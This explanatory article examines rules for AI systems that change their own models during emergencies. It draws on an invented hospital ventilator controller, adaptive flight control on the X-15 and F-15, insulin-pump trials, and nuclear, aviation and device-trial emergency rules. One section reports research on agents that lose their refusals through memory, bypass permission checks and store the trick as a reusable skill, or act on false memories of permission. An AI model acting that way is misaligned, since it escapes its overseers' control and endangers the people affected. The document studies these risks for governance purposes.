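# Rules for AI systems that change their own models in emergencies

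## What it means for a system to change itself in an emergency

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own model, settings, memory or program code after deployment. An emergency permission is a rule that lets a system do this, within written limits, during a declared emergency. The idea matters most for systems that protect life, such as the software that controls hospital equipment or parts of an aircraft. Makers usually lock the model in such a system before selling it, and regulators approve the locked version. An emergency can make that version unsuitable. A change made on the spot might correct the problem, but because nobody has had time to test it, it might also kill someone whom the old version would have kept alive.

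In a hypothetical case, a controller in ten hospitals sets the ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot, and a disease arrives that its developers never saw. When the controller raises the oxygen supply because a patient's blood oxygen has fallen, it is operating normally, applying an existing rule to a new reading. It modifies itself only when it changes the rule. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after delivery, makes a similar distinction. In a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while everything inside it stays fixed, and in a slow loop, lasting hours to months, accumulated experience alters the robot itself. The survey counts an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, if it lasts, and if the robot has some mechanism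 for starting changes on its own. A system permitted to change itself in an emergency would have to complete the slow loop in hours or less.

Adaptation in the field differs from using AI to build its own successors, which produces a new model for later release and leaves the system in use unchanged.

### From one threshold to the whole program

The smallest change a system can make to itself is to a threshold, a number that triggers an action, such as the blood-oxygen level that sets off an alarm. A slightly larger change adjusts a few coefficients, the numbers that set how much each measurement counts in a formula. For example, a coefficient might set how much a stiff lung should reduce the volume of each breath. Either change fits on one printed page that a physician can read.

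A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts together. A single weight rarely has a meaning that a physician could check, and retraining can change all of them. Engineers can instead leave the main weights alone and train a small added module that corrects the output. Nguyen and colleagues find that robotics researchers increasingly prefer small, reversible modules to changing the main weights directly. The invented ventilator controller takes this approach and can retrain only a small part of its model.

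Systems built around a language model also have stored notes about earlier cases and written instructions that the model receives with each task. Changing either can alter what the system does without changing the model's weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to govern AI whose abilities grow after training, gives the example of Big Sleep. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first agent based on a language model to discover a "zero day", a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

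Last, a system can rewrite its own program code. It can then change how it collects data, what it records and how it tests later changes, and so can disable the checks on everything else.

This order ranks changes by how much of the system they affect, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Changing one threshold, such as the highest pressure a ventilator may apply, could injure more patients than adding a whole module that engineers have tested. The parts also depend on one another. Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot that adds a skill to its library may also need a new control policy. Permission to change one part can therefore create pressure to change another.

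### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model stays the same in use until people install a new version, while an adaptive model keeps changing as new data arrive. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes the two by their results. A locked algorithm returns the same result each time it receives the same input, whereas an adaptive one may return a different result a month later for an identical patient. The FDA reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, and the AI software it had allowed onto the market by then was typically locked.

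FDA also split adaptation into two stages: "learning", when the algorithm works out a changed behaviour from new cases, and the "update", when the changed version goes into service. A permission can treat these stages differently. The invented controller could retrain all night on a spare computer without affecting any patients. The danger to them starts with the update, and a test or a signature can stop it there.

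The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It calls AI that is static in operation "learned" and AI that changes in operation "learning". The designer of a learned system puts every new version through safety assurance, which means showing that its risks are acceptable. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency classes this as a research topic and expects that such systems may need new regulations.

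A company can replace a locked model as often as it likes, and Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, updates one of its models several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). Three facts to establish about a model are therefore how often it changes, who installs the changes, and how far they spread. FDA asks companies about all three in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a guidance document it reissued in August 2025. In the 2024 text, FDA asks whether software will install changes automatically, people will review and install them, or the two will share the work. It is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests that companies limit the range of those changes.

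The same guidance separates changes that reach every device on the market from changes that differ between sites or patients. The company should describe the local conditions that justify any local changes. In an emergency, if each of the ten hypothetical hospitals trains its own version, a mistake affects only one hospital, but each version is trained on a tenth of the cases and staff have ten versions to keep track of. If the company pools the cases and sends one version to all ten, that version is based on better evidence, but a mistake affects every hospital.

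### Why a fixed model fails, and why the cure is slow

A trained model learns patterns in the cases its developers gave it, but not why those patterns hold. Suppose that nearly all the patients with low blood oxygen in the invented controller's training data also had stiff lungs, and that the model came to treat low blood oxygen as a sign of stiff lungs. If a disease then lowers blood oxygen but leaves the lungs elastic, the controller's settings will be wrong for many patients, even though the software has no fault and reports no error.

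Engineers call it distribution shift when a model is used on cases that no longer resemble its training data. Nguyen and colleagues list new environments, tasks and users among the causes, along with changes in the robot's body. Ordinary wear, drifting sensors and repairs all change a robot's body. Their evidence comes from robots, but the mechanism is statistical and should also apply to hospital software. Hospitals can find out how much performance a given system loses only by measuring it locally.

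The usual remedy is for the company to collect cases from the new conditions, find out how those patients fared, retrain the model, and test it on cases kept out of the training. The company also applies to the regulator if the change could significantly affect safety, unless the regulator has already approved a plan that covers it. None of this can begin until the new patients have arrived. FAA notes that the need to assure the safety of each update limits how often updates can come, and this limit applies even to willing and well-equipped companies. Better methods might shorten the work but will not remove it, because an update released without that assurance would be untested.

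Some of the delay comes from the form of the law more than from testing. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, traces the difficulty in the United States and Europe to an approval process designed for a product that doesn't change. Health regulators are moving from one-time approval towards control of changes over a product's whole life, according to *Update Opacity* (2026), a study of how rules treat changing AI systems. That helps with changes a company can foresee. A new disease is hard to describe in advance, but it may be possible to describe the type of adjustment it will require.

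There are good reasons for caution about the quick alternative. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), lists both model updates and changes in operating context among the things to which AI systems may be sensitive, so an update meant to deal with a changed context may itself cause problems. One well-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at its old ones. Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason current language models mostly stay static. In the invented hospitals, it would mean a controller that handles patients with the new disease better but mishandles a patient with asthma. Goemans and colleagues also describe how a safe model could become unsafe, either because someone feeds it poisoned data or because new training accidentally erases its earlier safety training.

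Nguyen and colleagues argue that a self-changing robot should maximise the useful work it does over its life, minus one penalty for losing skills it already had and another for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes. An emergency raises the second penalty almost automatically, because the robot is permitted to change itself then so that it can adapt quickly.

### The people around the system

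The provider is the company that makes the system and puts it on the market, which US device law calls the manufacturer. The operator is the hospital, agency or firm that uses the system, which the EU AI Act calls the deployer. The regulator is the public authority that decides whether the product may be sold and on what conditions. The person in charge on site is whoever has authority over the work at that moment and can take the system out of use. In a hospital, this might be the senior intensive-care physician on duty.

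The system itself is not on this list. The FAA tells the industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because describing AI as a colleague blurs who is responsible for safe operation. The agency considers the designer and the maintainer accountable unless the law assigns that duty to someone else.

Wilf-Townsend argues that the people who best understand a locked model usually also control what it can do. A model that learns in use shifts some of that control to its users, most of whom are less able to test it. Wilf-Townsend was writing about general-purpose models and called the predictions speculative, since in December 2025 no laboratory had released such a model that could update itself through everyday use. The argument fits a narrow medical controller at least as well. The provider's engineers know the model but have not seen the new patients, while the physicians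 see those patients every hour but cannot read the weights. If the model changes itself overnight based on local cases, neither group will have examined the new version, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm.

### The invented ventilator controller in numbers

The hypothetical controller makes 5,000 ventilator settings a week across its ten hospitals. A setting is unsafe if it could injure the patient unless somebody corrects it. The controller's settings are unsafe 2% of the time for ordinary patients and 8% of the time for patients with the new disease. When clinicians set the ventilators for the new disease without the controller, 5% of their settings are unsafe. The controller can retrain a small part of its model on local cases in an hour. A good change lowers its unsafe rate for the new disease to 3%, and a bad one raises it to 20%. For simplicity, the example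 assumes that every ventilated patient during the outbreak has the new disease.

| Who or what makes the settings (invented figures) | Unsafe per 100 | Unsafe per week |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, ordinary patients | 2 | 100 |
| Controller unchanged, new disease | 8 | 400 |
| Clinicians without the controller, new disease | 5 | 250 |
| Controller after a good change, new disease | 3 | 150 |
| Controller after a bad change, new disease | 20 | 1,000 |

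As the clinicians' row shows, once the disease arrives, the unchanged controller does worse than the clinicians it was helping, so the hospitals can improve matters by switching it off, without any self-modification. Compared with switching it off, a good change would prevent another 100 unsafe settings a week, while a bad one would add 750 a week, or between four and five an hour, for as long as it ran.

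The update also takes longer than the hour of retraining suggests, because the patients whose cases make retraining worthwhile arrive over days. One hospital makes about 71 settings a day, and at the outbreak's rate about six of them are unsafe. A version trained on one day's data from one hospital would have only those six failures to learn from, while all ten hospitals would supply about 57. When the retraining ends, it isn't possible to tell just by looking at the new version whether it belongs in the fourth or fifth row of the table.

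### No law found that names it

A limited search found no jurisdiction that explicitly permits AI systems to modify themselves in an emergency. Such a rule may exist, but related law gives little reason to expect one. In the EU, learning after deployment may count as "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new conformity assessment, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). US banking supervisors have long experience with models that firms revise, but when the federal agencies replaced their main guidance on 17 April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on self-changing agents in credit decisions, reports that US supervisors have no template for controlling changes in agentic systems, even in normal times.

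A hospital or ministry that wants an emergency permission must piece one together from laws written for other purposes. Product law governs updates to an approved system, emergency law sets out who may suspend ordinary procedures and for how long, and liability law determines who pays if a patient is hurt.

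## Deciding whether to permit it

Before a hospital or ministry permits self-modification, it should establish that nothing simpler would do. When a model no longer suits its patients, the hospital has at least four alternatives: leave the locked model running, switch to another mode that the provider tested before the emergency, wait for the provider to send a tested update over the network, or turn the system off and let staff do the work. Self-modification is worth permitting only if it would probably do less harm than the best of these over the same days, with the staff the hospital actually has.

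Comparing self-modification with the locked model alone makes it look better than it is. In the hypothetical ventilator example, clinicians already outperform the locked controller once the new disease arrives, so the modified controller has to outperform the clinicians.

The alternatives fail in different ways. Staff know how a locked model behaves, but only in the conditions they have seen. A pre-tested mode takes seconds to switch on and mostly behaves as expected, but someone must have foreseen the need for it, and someone must pick the right mode under pressure. A remote update lets the provider's engineers run their full tests, but this takes time. Handing over to people works only if there are enough of them. Each of the ten invented hospitals would have to find clinicians for about 71 extra settings a day during an outbreak, when some clinicians would be ill.

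Most of the evidence on how self-adjusting systems perform in life-critical work comes from aircraft and insulin pumps. Some of it compares a self-adjusting system directly with a fixed one, but none of it concerns a hospital controller facing a new disease.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its tail surfaces had a powerful effect in dense air and almost none at the top of a high flight, so no single control setting suited the whole flight. The most important setting was the gain, which determines how far the controller moves the tail in response to a given error. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that pilots could select the gains themselves in the first two aircraft. This was an early case of switching between fixed modes. The third aircraft had a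 controller called the MH-96, which set its own gains.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The controller compared the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the rate the aircraft achieved, and moved the tail to close the gap. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, which showed that the system was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore didn't need to know in advance which gain suited each speed and height. This form of self-modification altered very little of the system, because the controller changed only one number for each of three axes and the program itself stayed fixed.

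The MH-96 worked well for years. The aircraft made 65 flights with it, starting in December 1961, and pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight. It did better where the air was thin, particularly on re-entry, because its higher gain damped out oscillations before the forces on the aircraft built up. NASA judged it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

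It also had faults that engineers could see before the accident. Electrical noise or vigorous use of the stick could resemble the warning oscillation and drive the gain down just when the pilot needed it. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high. On two flights the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch corrections had used up all their available movement. Both times, large signals had swamped the small ones that the gain changer depended on, and the gain rose past its safe limit.

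Major Michael Adams flew the fatal flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct it second by second. Starting one minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft drifted sideways as it passed its peak of about 260,000 feet. Adams switched to a manual stick that controlled small steering rockets, and 56 seconds later he reported a spin. He came out of it half a minute after that, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died.

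Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the signs of malfunction were clear. The controller contributed at the end, when the loads from its oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have occurred. The aircraft therefore had a way to stop the adaptation, but it relied on Adams remembering to use it under what the reviewers call an extremely high workload.

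The original accident board focused more on the pilot. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and installing a heading display in the control room. The later NASA reviewers found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on how failures of power, controls and instruments combined to mislead him. A hospital that plans to hand control back to clinicians therefore has to consider what its displays will show them when the system is failing.

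*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is partly because such systems were rarely flown afterwards. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) says research on them declined because of the crash.

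In a 2008 simulation, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80% in mid-flight. The aircraft was lost under their reconstruction of the MH-96, but completed the manoeuvre under a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability under stated assumptions. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation can't support that conclusion, because it modelled only the partial loss of one control surface, whereas the actual electrical fault also affected the pilot's instruments, and it did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

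NASA has since returned to the idea more cautiously. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. It adjusts the gain of a conventional controller and goes back to the conventional design when adaptation isn't needed. The rocket first flew in November 2022.

### Simulated damage on an F-15

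In early 2006, NASA began flight tests of a modified F-15 fighter with small neural networks whose weights changed during flight, up to 80 times a second. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond like an ideal model. When the aircraft's response differed too much from the model's, the networks adjusted their weights until the difference shrank. Engineers could simulate damage through software, so pilots could fly with the same simulated damage with and without adaptation.

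One simulated failure made the nose of the aircraft less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the effect as a phase margin, the extra lag, in degrees, that a control loop can have before it becomes unstable.

| Simulated loss of stability | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 47° | 47° |
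| Moderate | 41° | 47° |
| Serious | 28° | 41° |
| Worst flown with adaptation | 17° | 46° |

Adaptation changed almost nothing when the damage was mild, but restored nearly all of the lost margin when it was worst. This is the best flight evidence here for letting a system change itself in an emergency, and it fits the X-15's record, where adaptation helped most at the extremes.

After this improvement, the networks' weights kept changing as the pilot repeated a demanding test manoeuvre, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the ideal model more closely, but its margin against fast vibrations shrank, and Bosworth warns that further adaptation could eventually have set the structure vibrating. The networks trained only on tracking error and had no measurement of stability. A version that keeps adapting after it passes its test may therefore become less safe, which is a reason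 to freeze a change once it has gone into service.

The other failure was a jammed tail surface, and the results were mixed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes how two pilots flew in close formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Adaptation generally improved pitch control, but one pilot found that the aircraft tended to rock from side to side in response to his corrections. For two of the three versions of the jam, he rated sideways control 7 with adaptation, compared with 4 and 3 without it. The other pilot did not have this problem.

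Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking largely to a single weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch controls. Another weight could have cancelled the effect, but it hardly changed. To stop the networks from constantly reacting to small errors, the engineers had set them to ignore any error less than 20% above those seen in a healthy aircraft. The roll errors stayed under that threshold even while the pilot was struggling, which prevented the adaptation he needed.

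The pilots adapted too. One pilot's rating of the damaged aircraft for precise tracking improved from 5 when he first encountered the jam to 3 on a later date, still without any help from the networks. He had learned, without realising it, to move the stick diagonally. Comparisons between machines and people often ignore this kind of learning. Clinicians who choose unsafe settings 5% of the time on the first day of an outbreak may do better by the end of the week.

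NASA's engineers then fixed the self-modifying system with an ordinary update. Working on the ground with recordings of earlier flights, they changed the networks' inputs, slowed their learning during violent manoeuvres and made the weights decay over time. In results published in 2009, Burken and colleagues report average ratings for precise tracking with the tail jammed of 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first design and 3 with the redesign, though they caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The largest roll error in one test manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesign.

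### Insulin doses that adjust to the patient

Medicine has better trial evidence, though from routine care. The "bionic pancreas" is a wearable device that reads a glucose sensor and doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. It starts from the user's body weight and keeps adjusting its dosing to that person, but the program that makes the adjustments doesn't change. In 2022 the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published a 13-week randomised trial of the device in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to usual care, which meant their existing method of taking insulin plus a continuous glucose monitor.

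Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over the preceding two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. After adjustment, the difference was half a percentage point. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with dangerously low blood sugar, below 54 milligrams per decilitre.

Severe low-sugar events occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Over 13 weeks, those rates amount to about ten events in the device group and three in the usual-care group. A trial of this size can establish a benefit that nearly everyone shares, but it can't rule out an increase in a rare and serious harm. An emergency change would reach patients with far less evidence than this.

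The trial also compared the whole device with usual care rather than with a locked version of the device, so it didn't measure how much of the benefit came from the adaptation. The FDA cleared the commercial version, the iLet, in May 2023. Its design is safer in one respect than a shared ventilator model, because each device adapts to one wearer and a bad adjustment harms only that person.

### Agents that lose safe behaviour

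The newest evidence concerns agents built on language models, which can keep notes on past work, write their own tools and train on their own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. One coding agent in the paper's tests refused 99% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54% after it had built up a memory of its own earlier work.

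In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of such risks, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen without an attacker. Suppose two coding agents find a way around a permission check. One finishes its task and keeps no record. The other gets a high score, stores the trick as a reusable skill and applies it to later jobs, and a model trained on those jobs may pick up the same habit. Both agents made the same mistake, but it persisted in the second because the scoring rewarded finished work regardless of how the agent did it.

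Gong and colleagues' survey describes several ways agents can lose safe behaviour. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even as its task performance improves. An agent can also store a successful method in memory without the conditions that made it safe. *EAL-Bench*, one of the studies in the survey, links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the experiments demonstrate a single failure and don't show harm building up over successive updates, and that an agent that forgets a skill has not necessarily become less safe. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing robotic systems have no explicit rule to stop an update from removing a safety-critical ability.

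These percentages don't carry over to a ventilator controller, which has no refusals to lose, but the mechanism could. If the invented controller retrained itself to restore blood oxygen quickly, it might settle on higher air pressures, which would improve its score but can injure some patients' lungs over several days. The F-15's networks had a similar weakness, since they reduced tracking error without any measure of stability. An estimate of the chance of a bad change should therefore include changes that improve the system's own score.

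### The ventilator example over a week

In the invented example, the locked controller made 400 unsafe settings a week, clinicians alone made 250, and the changed controller made 150 if the change was good and 1,000 if it was bad. If the chance of a bad change is 10%, the expected number after a change is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 235 a week, only 15 fewer than with clinicians alone.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of a bad change, the expected number is 150 + 850*p*. Setting this equal to the result of an alternative gives the break-even chance, above which self-modification does more harm than that alternative. The break-even chance is 250/850, or 29%, against the locked controller and 100/850, or 12%, against the clinicians. A ministry that compared self-modification with the locked controller instead of the clinicians would therefore accept more than twice the risk it should.

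Suppose that staff detect a bad change after a tenth of the week, about 17 hours, and restore the locked model (a later section explains how). The bad week then contains 100 unsafe settings from the changed model and 360 from the locked one, and the expected number falls to 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 460 = 181. The break-even chance against the clinicians rises to 100/310, or 32%. Without reversal, halving the chance of a bad change to 5% would give an expected 193, so in this example reliable reversal reduces unsafe settings more than halving that chance does.

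Having the clinicians take over is better than restoring the locked model, because they outperform it. If they take over after those 17 hours, the expected number is 168.

| Option (invented figures) | Expected unsafe settings in the week |
|---|---|
| Locked controller | 400 |
| Clinicians alone | 250 |
| Self-modification, 10% chance of a bad change, no reversal | 235 |
| Clinicians for three days, then a provider's update with a 2% chance of being bad | 203 |
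| Self-modification, bad change reversed to the locked model after 17 hours | 181 |
| Self-modification, clinicians take over from a bad change after 17 hours | 168 |

The provider's update does better than might be expected despite arriving three days late, because more testing makes it less likely to be bad. The self-modification rows also leave out the days needed to collect cases. If clinicians run the ventilators for the first two days, and the controller then changes itself but can be returned to the locked model, the expected number for the week is about 201, practically the same as waiting for the provider. Self-modification has a clear advantage in speed only where the provider is slow or out of reach, or where useful data arrive within hours.

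The table omits a pre-tested mode because its value depends on whether anyone foresaw something like the disease. If one existed with an unsafe rate of 4%, it would produce 200 unsafe settings a week without retraining.

### What the sum leaves out

Nobody would know the probabilities this precisely. A lead of 15 settings over the clinicians disappears if their unsafe rate is 4.6% instead of 5%, or if they improve steadily from 5% to 4% over the week, as the F-15 pilot improved with practice. The chance of a bad change is even harder to estimate. If the provider rehearsed 24 independent emergency changes and all of them turned out well, that would only just establish, at the 95% confidence level, that the chance of a bad change is below 12%. Eight good rehearsals would be enough for the 32% threshold. Rehearsals are useful evidence only if they resemble the real emergency. The first F-15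 design would have passed every rehearsal with an unstable nose and still caused trouble with a jammed tail. A later section covers the tests that can catch a bad version before it goes into service.

The calculation also assumes that staff will reverse bad changes. If they miss half of them for the whole week, the expected number rises from 181 to 208, and the break-even chance against the clinicians drops from 32% to 17%. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its final oscillation began, which was too little time for anyone to diagnose a fault. A ventilator fault usually leaves more time, but before relying on staff to step in, a hospital should work out how long they would have.

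An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If all ten hospitals run the same changed model, there is a 10% chance that they all get a bad version at once. If each hospital trains its own and the chance stays at 10% for each, the expected number of unsafe settings is the same, but there is a 65% chance that at least one hospital gets a bad version. A shared failure may do more damage than the same number of unsafe settings spread over several months, because it could overwhelm the staff who would have to correct them. However, separate versions would each learn from fewer cases, so the chance of each being bad would probably be higher than 10%.

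Also, clinicians correct some unsafe settings before they cause injury, and some settings do much more damage than others. A change that halved the number of minor errors but added a few lethal ones would look like a success in the table.

Finally, the sum doesn't show how the risk is divided among patients. Suppose 500 of the week's 5,000 settings are for patients who also have asthma. A change could reach the "good" total of 150 while making 15% of those patients' settings unsafe, as long as the rate for everyone else fell to 1.7%. Patients with asthma would then face three times the risk they would face with clinicians in charge, so that others could be safer. The hospital would save staff time and the provider would keep its product in use, but the patients, many of them sedated, could not be asked whether they accept the risk. Whoever grants the permission should therefore set a maximum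 acceptable risk for each vulnerable group as well as for the total, and do so before the outbreak, while doctors and patients' representatives still have time to object.

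## Defining the emergency and who declares it

An emergency permission has no effect until someone decides that an emergency has begun. Its trigger specifies which facts count, who declares the emergency, how long the declaration lasts and who may extend it. A ministry can work out months in advance that self-modification would sometimes be better than the alternatives, but during an emergency staff need a rule they can apply while patients are waiting.

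Writers of constitutions have faced this problem for much longer than engineers. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021), a study of the emergency clauses in national constitutions, lists what such a clause must settle: the conditions for an emergency, the extra powers it brings, and who may declare it, end it, use the powers and check that their use is legal. Countries settle these matters very differently. In Kazakhstan the head of the executive can declare an emergency alone, while in Liberia both chambers of parliament must approve.

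### The choices in a trigger

A trigger can rest on a measurement or on an official's judgement. If it rests on a measurement, such as the share of ventilator settings that are unsafe, anyone can check afterwards whether the hospital had reached the threshold. However, someone has to choose the measurement in advance, and an unforeseen emergency may not affect it. The new disease in the invented ventilator example lowers blood oxygen but leaves the lungs elastic, so an alarm based on lung stiffness would never go off. An official can respond to events that nobody predicted, but may be mistaken or frightened, or stand to gain from the declaration. A permission can combine the two by letting the official declare an emergency only after the measurement has reached the threshold.

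The drafter also has to decide whether one patient in danger is enough to count as an emergency. If ten hospitals share a model, a change made to save one patient affects every other ventilator patient at those hospitals. The physician can usually help that patient by overriding the controller, without changing the model. A one-patient trigger makes more sense for a device that adapts to a single wearer, like the insulin pump described earlier.

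Medical research ethics has a similar boundary. UC Irvine's *Emergency Use of a Test Article in a Life Threatening Situation*, a policy based on FDA rules, lets a physician use an unapproved product without prior ethics review if the patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment is acceptable and there is no time for the review. The physician must report the use within five working days. Any later use at the university needs review, because there has been time to arrange one since the first.

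The simplest safeguard on how long emergency powers last is automatic expiry. In Voigt's example of ancient Rome, an emergency dictator served for at most six months. The Senate declared the emergency and the consuls appointed the dictator, who could not be one of the serving consuls, so nobody could declare an emergency and then take the powers. Voigt also thinks it sensible that the person using the powers should not decide when they end. He cites a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to require a larger parliamentary majority for each extension. A hospital group can similarly require more senior approval for each renewal.

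Some constitutions distinguish several kinds of emergency and try to rank them by severity, according to *This time is different*, a study of emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under a similar ranking for an AI system, a less severe emergency could let staff switch the system off or choose a tested mode, and only the most severe would let the system change itself.

### Three rules for people who depart from approved practice

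In several fields, US law already lets people break safety rules to save lives. A nuclear plant's licence and technical specifications limit how staff may run it. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows the plant's licensee to take reasonable action that departs from them in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. On a plain reading, staff need to prove only that they could not readily see such an action at the time, not that none existed.

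Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. That is the lowest rank that can approve it, according to *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a clarification from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No one has to formally declare an emergency. But paragraph (dd) covers national security emergencies, which only an act of Congress or a presidential order can establish.

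The plant must tell the NRC about the departure within an hour, under the eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event continues, it must also report how well its measures are working and any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand. The eCFR also requires a later licensee event report for these departures.

The exception doesn't cover inconvenience. Sometimes a plant briefly breaches a specification, and obeying the rules would mean a shutdown that doesn't improve safety. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* provides a separate way for the regulator to decide not to enforce the requirement in such cases. Similarly, a hospital that wants a better-performing controller on an ordinary weekend should ask the regulator instead of declaring an emergency.

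The wording of the nuclear regulation may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February and March 2027 as the expected dates for final rules on reactor licensing and oversight. Anyone who borrows the wording should check it again once those rules are final.

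Pilots have more freedom. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule in that part of the aviation code, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot does not need approval and must send a written report only if the regulator requests one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible.

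The third exception concerns medical device trials. The company running a trial, called the sponsor, normally needs FDA approval before changing the trial plan. The eCFR's *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* lifts this requirement for a departure from the plan that protects a participant's life or physical well-being in an emergency. The sponsor must tell FDA within five working days of learning about the departure. Under the eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports*, the investigator, who conducts the trial on site, has up to five working days after the emergency to notify the sponsor and the ethics board. FDA may therefore learn of the departure up to ten working days after the emergency.

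| Rule | Test for necessity | Who decides | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Immediate need to protect the public, and no adequate permitted action immediately apparent | A licensed senior operator, at minimum, before the action | To the NRC within one hour |
| Aircraft, 14 CFR 91.3 | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action; departure only as far as necessary | The pilot in command | In writing, if the regulator requests it |
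| Device trial, 21 CFR 812.35(a)(2) | Emergency in which the departure protects a participant's life or physical well-being | Not specified; in practice usually the investigator | To FDA within five working days of the sponsor learning of it |

None of these three tests contains a number, and all of them leave the decision to human judgement. They differ partly because the people applying them have different amounts of time and help. A pilot may have seconds and nobody to consult, whereas a nuclear control room always has a senior operator while the reactor is running.

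The nuclear test suits self-modification best because it makes people consider the permitted alternatives, which matter most in the ventilator example. Its reporting deadline also fits, because a bad change in all ten hospitals would produce about six unsafe settings an hour. A regulator who learned of the change within the hour could step in almost at once. After five working days, there would already have been about 1,000 unsafe settings.

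Article 46 of the EU AI Act also contains an exception, but it concerns an authority's permission to put a system into use, so a later section covers it with other approvals.

### When software makes the departure

The nuclear, pilot and trial exceptions can work without expiry dates because they assume a person who acts and then stops, so the departure from the rules normally ends with the emergency. For example, a pilot who breaks a speed limit to land a burning aircraft does not change the limit for the next flight. But when a controller changes its own model, it changes how it will treat every later patient, including those who arrive after the danger has passed, so a permission for software needs an expiry date.

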